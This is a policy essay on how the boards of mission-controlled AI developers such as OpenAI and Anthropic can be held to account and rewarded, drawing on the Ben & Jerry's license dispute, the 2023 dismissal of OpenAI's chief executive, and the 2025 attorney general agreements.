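# Holding the boards of mission-controlled AI companies to account, and rewarding them for serving the public

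## Who controls these companies and what holding them to account would take

OpenAI and Anthropic develop some of the most capable AI systems, and both have raised many billions of dollars from investors. A nonprofit foundation chooses OpenAI's board of directors, and a trust, rather than investors, chooses most of Anthropic's. A company's board appoints its chief executive and has the final say over its affairs. The foundation and the trust both exist to serve a public mission, roughly that advanced AI should benefit humanity, and the people who run them pick their own successors. A company built this way is a mission-controlled developer.

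The founders of these companies worried that directors who answer only to investors might release a dangerous system because a delay would cost money, so they wanted people at the top who could refuse. That leaves open who would find out what those people decided, correct them when they go wrong, and perhaps reward them when they serve the public well. In an ordinary company the stockholders do all of this, but most of their methods stop working when directors serve a mission instead of stockholders.

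### How ordinary directors answer to stockholders

Stockholders own a corporation's shares, and directors oversee the business for them. Anthropic described what ties directors to stockholders in the September 2023 statement that introduced its trust. Stockholders elect directors, can remove them, and can sue them for breaching their fiduciary duties, the legal duties to act with care and loyalty. Companies also often pay directors partly in stock, so directors gain financially when they make stockholders richer.

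Lawsuits give stockholders only a limited check on directors. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. Stockholders can win a suit against a director who steers a contract to a relative, but rarely against one who simply made a bad decision. For bad decisions, they rely on elections and the share price.

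The share price disciplines directors partly through fear of a takeover. When the price falls, an outside bidder can buy the company cheaply and replace the board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter that the Harvard Law Review published in 2025, summarizes an argument by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales that this threat can push companies to give up ethical choices that reduce profit, a process they call "amoral drift". Suppose a company forgoes some profit to avoid polluting. A bidder offers a good price for the shares, planning to pollute and earn more. Each small stockholder might prefer the cleaner company but sells, knowing that one holding will not decide the outcome. Directors who want to keep their seats anticipate this and start polluting before a bidder appears.

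All these ties pull directors toward the stockholders' financial interests, as Anthropic observed in 2023. Customers, workers and suppliers have some protection because they can bargain over their terms with a company, but the general public has no contract to bargain over. If an AI system disrupts an economy or helps someone build a weapon, the harm falls on people who were never party to any deal, which economists call an externality. Directors may care about the people harmed, but those people can't vote in the election of directors.

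### Nonprofits, benefit corporations and purpose trusts

A nonprofit corporation has directors but no stockholders. Its directors owe their duties to the organization's purpose and may not take a share of its earnings. Because there are no stockholders to elect directors, the sitting directors usually fill vacancies themselves, and lawyers call such a board self-perpetuating. In most cases, only fellow directors and the state attorney general, a US state's chief legal officer, can sue to enforce a charity's duties. Nonprofit directors therefore face almost none of the checks and incentives that stockholders create for ordinary directors, and outside oversight falls mostly to a busy attorney general.

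OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies. Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, governs PBCs under the *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter of the Delaware Code. Section 362 of title 8 requires a PBC's managers to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in the company's founding certificate.

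That balance gives directors more freedom than obligation. Under section 365, a director owes no one a duty on account of their interest in the public benefit. A balancing decision satisfies the director's duties if it was informed and disinterested, and if some person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve of it. Only stockholders with a minimum holding can bring a claim that the board struck the balance wrongly. A board could therefore lean heavily toward returns year after year with little legal risk under this law. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that the PBC form permits directors to weigh the public's interests but does not make them answer to the public.

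Anthropic therefore added a purpose trust. In an ordinary trust, one person (the settlor) gives property to a trustee, who manages it for named beneficiaries, and the beneficiaries can sue a trustee who mismanages it. A purpose trust has a stated aim instead of beneficiaries. Because nobody has a personal interest in monitoring the trustee, the settlor has to appoint someone to enforce the terms. If the settlor doesn't, a court does.

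### Who controls OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, and held 26% of its stock when the present structure took effect in October 2025. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review that campaigners published a year later, reports that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

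Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the company's seven directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The seven co-founders jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the other three board seats, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), which the company filed before selling stock to the public. Anthropic completed that sale on November 20 at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). The new stockholders will generally be unable to change the result of any vote.

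In their working paper *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Harvard legal scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter call the people at the top of such structures "guardians", meaning self-appointed people who can override investors for the sake of a mission.

### Four parts of accountability

Fried and Reiter count guardians as accountable to investors if investors can replace them. That definition suits a paper about investors' risks, but it is too narrow for accountability to the public, because the power to replace someone is of little use to a person who cannot find out what happened or has no standard for judging it. Accountability in the fuller sense has four parts, and an ordinary listed company provides all of them.

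| Part | What it settles | In an ordinary listed company |
|---|---|---|
| A standard | What counts as doing the job well | Returns to stockholders |
| Information | How an outsider would know | Audited accounts and a daily share price |
| Someone entitled to judge | Who may act on that knowledge | The stockholders |
| A consequence | What then happens to the director | Removal, a lawsuit, or a gain or loss on the director's own shares |

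Mission-controlled developers have trouble with every row.

The companies' missions are too short and broad to be good standards. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most work, benefits all of humanity. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, compared the OpenAI nonprofit's tax filings and found that an earlier, slightly more exacting version of the mission spoke of AI that "safely benefits humanity", while the filing for 2024 omitted "safely" (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). He argues that it will be hard to hold OpenAI's boards to account for safety when their mission does not mention it. His argument has force, but a mission statement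 is the vaguest standard available. An agreement with a regulator or a company's published safety policy can be far more specific.

Section 366 of the Delaware statute requires a PBC's board to report on the public benefit at least every two years, but the board itself chooses the objectives and the measures of success. It has to send the report only to stockholders unless the company's own rules provide for more.

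Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that "it's really hard to know how well a company is governed", because companies do not have to publish much about it. A stock market listing makes more information public. In May 2026, Fried and Reiter noted that full details of how stockholders could override Anthropic's trust were still not public, but by the end of October the company's long registration statement was available. Even so, Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit rule that sends decisions to Anthropic's board, such as whether to release a powerful but possibly dangerous model.

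Most of the people who can hold these boards to account have little reason to do so on the public's behalf. Members of the public have the most to lose from a reckless AI company, but they cannot bring a claim under the PBC statute. Stockholders can, but they have a reason to do so only when the board's mistakes lose them money. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* makes this point about Anthropic's trust. According to the company's legal advisers, the company and certain large, long-standing groups of stockholders can enforce the trust's terms. Such stockholders might well sue trustees who cost them money, but presumably not trustees who allow something unsafe and profitable. Where a charity is in control, as at OpenAI, an attorney general can act for the public.

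Directors who are held to account may face embarrassment, the loss of a seat, a court order or damages. PBC directors are unlikely to have to pay damages. Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying for many breaches of duty, though not for bad faith or disloyalty. Under Section 365, a director's failure to balance the three interests doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty if the director had no conflict of interest, unless the company's certificate provides otherwise.

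### Independence against accountability

In law and economics, an agent acts on behalf of a principal, who can instruct and dismiss the agent. The directors of an ordinary company are agents, and the stockholders are their principals. In a mission-controlled developer, it is hard to find anyone fit to be the principal.

If investors can remove the directors, the mission lasts only as long as the investors tolerate it. Once it costs them enough money, they can install a board that agrees with them, and a sensible board will avoid provoking them. If nobody outside the board can remove the directors, they are what Fried and Reiter call "agents without principals". They may be wise and public-spirited, but if they turn out to be careless or fixated on one cause, nothing corrects them, and they will choose their own successors. Frazier described the selection of Anthropic's trustees as "a gamble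 of sorts on the character of those individuals", and the description fits any self-perpetuating board.

Anthropic said in 2023 that its trust had to be hard to undo while the stakes were high, but also that people rarely get such a thing right on the first try. Its designers therefore included a failsafe, which Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch", that let a sufficiently large majority of stockholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The arrangement has since changed. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the registration statement at length, concludes that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trust (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Founders and employees probably care more about the mission than an average investment fund does, but they also have a large financial interest in the company. Each co-founder owns about 240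 million ordinary shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80% of that.

OpenAI's structure is also mixed. The Foundation alone can appoint the company's directors, but it has only a "non-exclusive" right to fire them, according to the *November Update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's first restructuring plan. Someone else can therefore remove a director, but only the Foundation can choose the replacement.

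The dilemma is also less strict than it first looks, for two reasons. First, a court or an attorney general, and not only investors, could hold some of the power to correct the guardians. Each might know too little or fail to act, though, and a new overseer can itself need overseeing. Anthropic described its trust as "a different kind of stockholder", which gave the directors somebody other than investors to answer to, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* asked who would police the trust. Second, some forms of accountability take away little independence. Guardians who have to publish their reasons or let an inspector see their records still have the final say, though they can no longer decide unobserved.

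### Why the mission is hard to reward

If nobody can safely hold the power to dismiss guardians, a company might try to pay them for doing well. An ordinary company can do this because it reports its profit every quarter, accountants can check the figure, and a contract can refer to it. But benefit to humanity has no agreed unit, and people disagree about whose benefit counts and over how many years.

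If a board holds back a new model for six months of further testing, the lost revenue will show up in the accounts almost at once, but any harm the delay prevented will not be recorded anywhere. If a competitor releases a similar model in the meantime, the delay may have prevented nothing. A pay committee reviewing the decision a year later would have a precise figure for the lost revenue but could only argue about the benefit.

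Fried and Reiter conclude that, because the goal is open-ended, a firm "cannot provide incentives to induce guardians to pursue their mission". That is a little too strong. Somebody could check whether a board commissioned the tests it had promised and read the results before approving a release, and a fee could depend on the answer. Such a fee would usefully reward diligence, but a diligent board can still make the wrong decision.

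Stock, the obvious substitute, rewards the profit-seeking that guardians are there to resist. Directors can feel the pull of profit without owning stock themselves. OpenAI's Foundation grows richer as the company does, which OpenAI presents as a way of aligning long-term incentives. But Aprill told Stokel-Walker that with so many of the Foundation's directors also on the company's board, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

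### Doing too little and doing damage

Most critics of these structures expect guardians to do too little. A developer needs enormous sums for computing power and must keep its best researchers. Investors can decline to put in more money, and a large technology partner can press its own terms. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls employees, suppliers and others "superstakeholders" if they hold a significant stake in a company's future profits and the company cannot easily replace them. Shielding the board from stockholders' votes does not reduce their influence. On this view, the guardians keep their formal powers but gradually stop using them.

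Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen, but add that guardians can also do too much. Guardians with neither a principal nor a clear reward may take a drastic step in the mission's name that hurts investors and also sets back the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". They found only three firms that have ever had both outside investors and guardians whose mission conflicted sharply with those investors' interests, and they count two of them as double trouble. These cases show that the danger is real, but three firms are far too few to show how common it is.

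Outsiders will notice guardians who do damage more readily than guardians who do too little. Inaction leaves a series of routine approvals and no single event that clearly went wrong, while damage produces a crisis that is felt immediately by investors, who have lawyers and money. Remedies for one failure also make the other more likely. A failsafe controlled by investors limits the damage guardians can do, but Fried and Reiter acknowledge that it also makes guardians more likely to do too little. Stronger insulation has the reverse effect. A proposal to make guardians "more accountable" therefore means little unless it specifies to whom they would be accountable and which of the two failures it is meant to prevent.

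## Two boards that overrode investors: Ben & Jerry's in 2021 and OpenAI in 2023

Fried and Reiter count two firms as "double trouble", OpenAI and the Vermont ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. At each, directors whom investors supposedly could not remove made a decision that investors strongly opposed. Other people soon reversed the decision, and most of the directors eventually lost their seats.

### What Unilever agreed to in 2000

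Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and used it to promote causes such as livable wages and sustainable farming. By 1999 its stock had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, which attracted buyers. Unilever, a consumer-goods conglomerate, bought the whole company in 2000 after accepting an unusual division of power to win the deal.

Unilever appointed the chief executive, who ran the business and controlled its money and staff. The board had only the powers listed in the agreements. Unilever filled two of the eleven seats, and independent directors, called Class I directors, held the other nine. The Class I directors elected their own colleagues and successors, and only a majority of them could request the removal of one of them. The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and for protecting its brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing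 the trademark in any way that a majority reasonably found inconsistent with the brand's "essential integrity". The mission could evolve but had to stay consistent with the historical one, which the company's articles described as progressive and "nonpartisan".

The independent directors could therefore block some decisions, but they had no staff or budget of their own. For two decades they and Unilever settled their quarrels in private, though tensions were frequent and the directors at times considered suing. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The board later said that it had objected that the closure would devastate the local economy, and that Unilever gave way.

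### The Israeli license

Since the late 1980s a businessman named Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream under license in Israel and in the territories it has occupied since 1967. Around 2014 activists began pressing the board to end sales in the territories. Anuradha Mittal, who became chair in 2018 and also ran a nonprofit called the Oakland Institute, increasingly supported their demand. In 2020 the company amended Zinger's license to exclude the territories, but he kept selling there. He had little choice, because Israeli law forbids a company from discriminating between customers by location.

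On July 19, 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the license when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive had added a promise that the company would "stay in Israel through a different arrangement". The board had wanted to leave that promise out, and told NBC that the announcement did not reflect its position. Given the Israeli law, Fried and Reiter infer that the directors meant to leave Israel altogether.

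Politicians and investors reacted quickly. The US State Department condemned the movement to boycott Israel, and at least six states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger sued, and so did stockholders who said that Unilever had hidden the risk from them. Nelson Peltz, an investor known for pushing companies to change course, advised Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. Peltz joined Unilever's board in July 2022, and Jope announced his retirement that September.

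It is harder to establish how much the decision cost Unilever. Fried and Reiter report that the company lost almost $10 billion of stock market value in a very short period, while Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the fall at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But Unilever also published disappointing results that July, and the headline of Fried and Reiter's source for the drop links it to rising commodity prices. The headline of their source for Jope's departure mentions the "GSK debacle", Unilever's failed attempt to buy the drugmaker's consumer-health business. By Gioino's count, the states sold almost $1 billion of holdings, less than 1% of a company then worth about $150 billion. The boycott clearly harmed Unilever, but these figures don't separate that harm from the effects of the company's other troubles.

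In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger, giving him everything he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely. This included the Hebrew trademarks and the right to register Arabic ones, but not the English trademarks. The settlement made him the owner of the business, whereas before the announcement he had held a license that Ben & Jerry's could decline to renew.

### How the owner replaced the directors

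The board sued Unilever in July 2022, arguing that the transfer took away its control of a brand it was responsible for protecting. The two sides settled in December. Unilever agreed to pay $5 million in two installments to human rights groups that Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent, and later added $2 million a year for Palestinian almond farmers. Unilever rejected Mittal's first choice of groups, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. Mittal picked two other groups, and Unilever refused again. In November 2024 the board filed a second lawsuit, which also accused Unilever of blocking its public statements about Israel.

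In June 2025 Unilever used its control of the money and stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that had been receiving about $5 million a year. Unilever said the trustees had resisted oversight. By the end of that year it had spun off its ice cream brands into a new listed company, Magnum.

Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws almost at once. It imposed a nine-year term limit that counted years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two other directors. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct, which the board described as an "allegiance pledge" (Insurance Journal's *Ben & Jerry's Board Says More Directors Face Removal*, 2025). By late January 2026 six of the eight directors had left, and the remaining two had links to the parent company or to Unilever (Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud*, 2026). A Magnum spokesperson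 said three of the departed directors "chose to make themselves ineligible to serve" by refusing to sign (Fortune's *They ain't got no soul*, 2026).

The 2000 terms protected directors from dismissal by the owner, but Magnum got around this by rewriting the qualifications for the job, which every independent director either failed or refused to meet. Its right to do so is still in dispute. Fried and Reiter point out that for more than four years all the parties had behaved as if nobody could remove these directors. If the courts uphold the change, the board was less insulated than everyone believed.

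The former directors added a challenge to the bylaw changes to their lawsuit. On August 21, 2026, federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that neither the independent directors nor the foundation had the right, called standing, to sue on the company's behalf. Castel acknowledged that the board's authority was "in tension" with the limits on its power to sue, but the agreements listed the board's powers exhaustively and suing for the company was not among them (DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*, 2026). The directors may still contest the new eligibility rules and, on their own behalf, pursue missed payments from the 2022 settlement (Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026).

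This ruling exposes a serious weakness in the 2000 merger agreement. The agreement entitled Ben & Jerry's to a court order if Unilever broke the terms. But the company acts through a chief executive whom the owner appoints and who is unlikely to sue the owner. The directors who did want to sue could not do so in the company's name. A mission board with no right to go to court has to rely on the goodwill of the party it is supposed to restrain.

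Days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors: a civil rights lawyer, the head of a progressive think tank and the director of an environmental nonprofit. The company found them through a recruitment agency, according to ESG Post's *Ben & Jerry's appoints three independent directors to strengthen social mission governance*. Cohen told Wells-Spackman, a reporter for the Vermont news site VTDigger, that they seemed like "really, really good people" but that the company had added them illegally. A company spokesperson responded that the appointments followed the merger agreement. The new directors' backgrounds fit the social mission well enough, but under the original terms sitting independent directors would have chosen them, and none were left.

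Magnum has also sued Mittal in return, accusing her in a September 2026 filing of breaching her fiduciary duties by putting friends on the board and channeling about $350,000 from the foundation to the Oakland Institute. Her lawyer called the accusations part of a campaign to intimidate her over her advocacy for Palestinian rights (Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026). The court has not yet decided whether they are true. Fiduciary duties handle conflicts of interest better than other kinds of misconduct, and a watchdog had complained to the US tax authorities about one such payment, of $104,000, in 2021. Yet Magnum made its claim five years later, in response to a lawsuit from the directors.

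### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's directors had far more formal power. In 2019 the nonprofit moved its operations into a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and the nonprofit's directors had complete control of the subsidiary. Microsoft invested $1 billion at the start and later committed up to $13 billion. The structure capped investors' profits, and a notice advised them to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation". As far as Fried and Reiter can tell, the directors had no obligation except to the mission and owned little or no equity.

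OpenAI's board had six members on the morning of November 17, 2023. Chief executive Sam Altman, chair Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. The other three were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive; and Tasha McCauley of the RAND Corporation. At noon, Sutskever and the three outside directors told Altman by video call that they were dismissing him as chief executive and as a director. Brockman, whom they had left out of the call, resigned in protest. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

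The directors told the public little more than that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and that they had lost confidence in him. They gave no examples then or in the days that followed, so employees and investors had to guess whether he had lied about money, hidden a safety problem or simply fallen out with his colleagues.

Microsoft soon offered to hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group, and it made clear that other OpenAI staff could join them. About 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees, even Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reversed its decision and resigned. Within five days of his dismissal, Altman was chief executive again, and only one of the four, D'Angelo, kept a board seat.

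Microsoft had no seat on the board and no vote on the dismissal. It had influence because it was willing to hire the entire staff, and because it was both a major investor in OpenAI and its supplier of computing power. The employees had no vote either, but the company was worth little without them, and many owned equity in it. These two groups held the directors to account in the sense that they imposed a consequence. But neither group had seen the directors' evidence or owed anything to the public that the directors were supposed to serve.

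### Disputed motives

The directors gave fuller accounts after they had lost. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* quotes one of them as saying that the aim had been "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission". In a May 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years. She said that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman gave them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former directors testified that Altman had misled them, Gioino reports. The jury's verdict against Musk doesn't settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman, because the jury had to decide only Musk's claims.

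The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the episode for a committee of OpenAI's new board, interviewing dozens of people and reading more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. According to the summary, WilmerHale concluded that trust had broken down between the old board and Altman, and that the decision to remove him did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm found that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

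The review and the directors both describe a loss of trust, but they disagree about what it had to do with the mission. A nonprofit board that can't rely on what its chief executive tells it about safety can't do its main job, even if no particular product alarms it. On this reasoning, a dismissal over candor was also about safety. However, the new board had an interest in closing the affair and the old directors in defending themselves, and because the full report is unpublished, outsiders can't check either account against the evidence.

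### Did the guardians defeat their own mission?

Fried and Reiter attribute double trouble to the guardians having neither a principal nor a reward. Someone in that position can take a drastic step without much thought for whether it will work. They accept that harm to investors is not by itself a failure, because a mission-controlled company is supposed to give up some profit. The arrangement fails when the guardians also achieve the opposite of what they set out to do, as Fried and Reiter think both boards did. They conclude that guardians can be "worse than useless".

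Ben & Jerry's is the better of Fried and Reiter's two examples. The directors thought the sales were inconsistent with the company's values, and they ended up with a seller who no longer needed their permission. If they had done nothing, they would have kept the power to let the license lapse later. Zinger did not get the English trademarks, which one could call a partial success, though the directors evidently did not see it that way, since they went to court to stop the transfer. Fried and Reiter raise the possibility in a footnote that "taking a stand" may have mattered more to the directors than succeeding. If so, the directors got some of what they wanted, at Unilever's expense.

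Still, the Ben & Jerry's directors failed largely because Unilever had the legal power to transfer the Israeli business to someone else. A board that controlled the whole company could have let the license expire and accepted the losses. The case is therefore good evidence that guardians who misjudge the limits of their power can make things worse, but weaker evidence about guardians with full control, like those at OpenAI. Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in a private arbitration linked to one of the disputes the paper covers. This is a reason to look closely at how the paper describes the parties, though it doesn't invalidate the argument.

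OpenAI fits the argument less well. Its investors faced a total loss for a few days but did not suffer one. On the mission, Fried and Reiter observe that Altman stayed, that most of the directors who dismissed him left, and that researchers with a reputation for caution, among them Sutskever and Murati, later founded competing firms. Fried told Gioino that "it seems like overall safety has been harmed". He may be right, but safety-minded staff had left OpenAI before without any board crisis, including the group that founded Anthropic in 2021. When such researchers move to another laboratory, OpenAI may also become less careful without AI in general becoming more dangerous, and OpenAI's mission concerns humanity as a whole. Nobody can observe how the company would have behaved if the directors had not challenged Altman, so nobody can know whether they set back their mission.

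The cases are few, and both come from moments when the arrangements broke down in public. Ben & Jerry's board had operated for about twenty years before its dispute, and it may have saved a factory in that time. Fried and Reiter acknowledge those two decades and do not claim that guardians always fail. Neither board had to decide whether to hold back a profitable system because it might be dangerous, which is the decision AI companies have guardians to make. The Ben & Jerry's dispute was about a trademark license in a bitter political conflict, and the OpenAI dispute was about whether to trust the chief executive.

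Even a sound refusal might do little good if only one or two AI companies have guardians because, as Fried and Reiter point out, "unguarded" firms would rush to take whatever business a guarded firm gave up. A board weighing a drastic step therefore has to consider what competitors will do next, as well as whether its own company will survive. Still, a delay at a leading company could give regulators or rivals useful information about a danger.

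### Too strong or too weak?

The OpenAI crisis also supports the opposite complaint. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, Altman's return suggests that OpenAI "may already have drifted substantially" from its commitments. The chapter attributes his reinstatement to Microsoft and the staff. It considers such "superstakeholders" a bigger danger to the mission than stockholders. After the crisis, prominent figures from government and technology mostly replaced the safety-focused directors, which the chapter treats as consistent with the company's shift toward commercial goals.

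The amoral drift thesis does not easily explain why the board acted at all. A board that had slowly given in to commercial pressure would not have dismissed a popular chief executive at such risk to the company. Fried and Reiter's account explains the dismissal better, while amoral drift better explains why it lasted only five days. Together, the two accounts describe directors who could make a drastic decision but could not carry it through. One failure may also lead to the other, because directors who have watched their predecessors lose their seats will think hard before they try anything similar. Fried expects such caution from OpenAI's present board, which keeps control of the company under its 2025 structure, and told Gioino that its members are "probably not going to do anything crazy".

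*Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, a student note by van den Hoek (2025), gives a more favorable account of Ben & Jerry's. It compares ways of protecting a social mission after a sale, and concludes that formal allocations of control, such as the independent directors' majority on the board, had proved "surprisingly resilient" and far more effective than contractual promises about how the owner would behave. It found that mission statements, general vetoes and caps on investors' returns gave limited practical protection. That ranking was plausible in spring 2025, when the board had survived four years of open conflict with a much larger owner, but by the following January the board had no independent directors.

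Van den Hoek did not expect the arrangement to withstand everything the owner might do. The note argues that the sale of the company in 2000 "sealed its fate", and that fiduciary duties give little help to founders who give up ownership and control. Events since then support this more pessimistic part of the note. The independent majority could outvote the owner's two appointees while it existed, but the owner could write bylaws and cut off funds. If the former directors win their remaining challenge to the eligibility rules, the formal division of control will look more secure than it does now.

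### What a reviewer, reasons or an appeal could have changed

Neither arrangement included a neutral person who could review a drastic decision before it took effect. At Ben & Jerry's, that person would have had a fairly precise question to answer, because the agreement let the board block a license that it "reasonably" found inconsistent with the brand. Fried and Reiter argue that a boycott was outside the historical mission and hardly nonpartisan. The board could reply that its power over licensing rested on a separate clause about the integrity of the brand. An arbitrator could have chosen between these readings in 2021, while the license still had more than a year to run. Instead, Unilever sold the Israeli business and the first lawsuit ended in a settlement, so no court decided who was right.

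The later arbitration suggests that a ruling can settle what an agreement means without ending the conflict. The arbitrator gave a clear answer about Mittal's first choice of charities, but within months the two sides were in conflict again over her second. The ruling couldn't make them want the same thing, and by 2024 they had stopped trying to accommodate each other. Review would probably have done more good in 2020, when the board first asked managers to plan an end to the sales. Any competent adviser would have warned the directors then that Israeli law ruled out a partial withdrawal and that Unilever could work around a total one.

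A duty to give reasons would have changed less at Ben & Jerry's, because the board announced its reasons and its critics understood them. At OpenAI, the lack of reasons was a large part of the problem. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and four directors who would not tell them what he had done. Specific examples, backed by documents, might have persuaded some of them to wait. They might also have changed nothing, since the staff were loyal to Altman and had money at stake. Detailed accusations would also have carried legal risks for the directors. But a board that knows it must write down its reasons has to find out first whether they are good enough, and WilmerHale faulted the directors for skipping a full inquiry.

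The directors had a reason to act quickly and in secret. Toner has said they believed Altman would do everything he could to undermine them if he learned of their plans. An ordinary requirement to consult employees or investors beforehand would have alerted him. A confidential outside reviewer could have tested the evidence without alerting him, while there was still time to choose a milder step, such as suspending him during an investigation. A suspension would have left the final decision open, giving staff less reason to leave at once. The reviewer would have needed the trust of both sides and the authority to publish a conclusion, because a private opinion would not have reassured 700 employees with job offers elsewhere.

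An appeal after the dismissal would have had to move very fast, because employees and Microsoft secured Altman's return in less than a week, while courts and regulators usually take months. The attorneys general of Delaware and California already had authority over OpenAI's nonprofit and could have examined the decision on the public's behalf, but the directors had no duty to consult them before acting, and no official inquiry could have finished before Altman returned.

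## The attorneys general's 2025 agreements with OpenAI

The 2023 board crisis ended before any public official could act. OpenAI's next attempt to change who controlled its business took more than a year, which gave two state attorneys general time to intervene. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. By the end of October 2025, Delaware's Kathleen Jennings and California's Rob Bonta had obtained 20 concessions in return for not opposing a different plan. Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding. These restructuring agreements added specific duties to OpenAI's one-sentence mission.

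### Where an attorney general's power comes from

A charity has no owners, and the people it exists to help often don't know they have anything at stake. American states therefore let the attorney general act on those people's behalf. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Jennings represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

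An attorney general can demand a charity's records, question its directors and take them to court. A judge can then stop a transaction, order the return of misused assets or, in serious cases, remove directors. But the attorney general has to persuade the judge, and the business judgment rule generally protects nonprofit directors too. The attorney general therefore has strong power over directors who sell a charity's assets too cheaply, but little over those who merely show poor judgment. Many disputes never reach court, because the attorney general explains what would provoke a lawsuit and the charity changes its plans.

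Both Delaware and California had this power over OpenAI, which incorporated in Delaware in December 2015 and also registered as a charity in California, where it is based. California's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act makes the state's attorney general responsible for supervising charities from other states if they do business or hold assets in California.

Nobody tested how far California's power went. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state that chartered a corporation governs its internal relations, such as its directors' duties. Campaigners told Bonta that the doctrine did not prevent him from acting. OpenAI's lawyers declined to argue the point in their *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) while their talks with both states were going well. But they rejected the campaigners' comparison with nonprofit health providers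 that became for-profit in the 1990s, because those cases relied on statutes that did not apply to OpenAI.

Bonta and Jennings got most of their leverage from the threat of a lawsuit. Jennings wrote to OpenAI in October 2024 asking to review any conversion before it took effect. According to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024), billions of dollars of investment were at stake, and a challenge from Jennings could delay the plan. OpenAI needed money quickly, so it had good reason to settle.

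### The argument over the December 2024 plan

Under the December plan, OpenAI's business would have become a public benefit corporation that ran its own affairs. The nonprofit would have kept a minority of the stock and hired staff for charitable projects in fields such as health care and education. Press reports in January 2025 valued its proposed stake at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) puts that at between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used.

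OpenAI based its case on the cost of computing power. Its lawyers told Bonta that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had needed more than 17,000 times as much computing power as the first GPT. They said donations could never cover such costs, while Google planned to spend $75 billion on AI in 2025 and Meta up to $65 billion. Many investors had declined to invest in OpenAI because it capped their returns and did not offer ordinary shares. Others had invested on the condition that OpenAI change its structure soon. Fried and Reiter name SoftBank as one investor that wanted the cap removed. OpenAI's lawyers argued that if it fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead.

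This is a good argument for issuing ordinary shares, but a much weaker one for ending the nonprofit's control. In May 2025, OpenAI kept its plan to issue ordinary shares but dropped its plan to end nonprofit control.

Critics based their argument on the nonprofit's legal purpose. *An Open Letter*, published by the Not For Private Gain campaign in April 2025, pointed out that OpenAI's articles commit it to ensuring that AGI benefits everyone and rule out private gain as a purpose. Building AGI is only one way to pursue that purpose. The letter quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman: "The true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI." On this view, directors who gave up control to raise money for building AGI would be sacrificing the purpose for one way of pursuing it.

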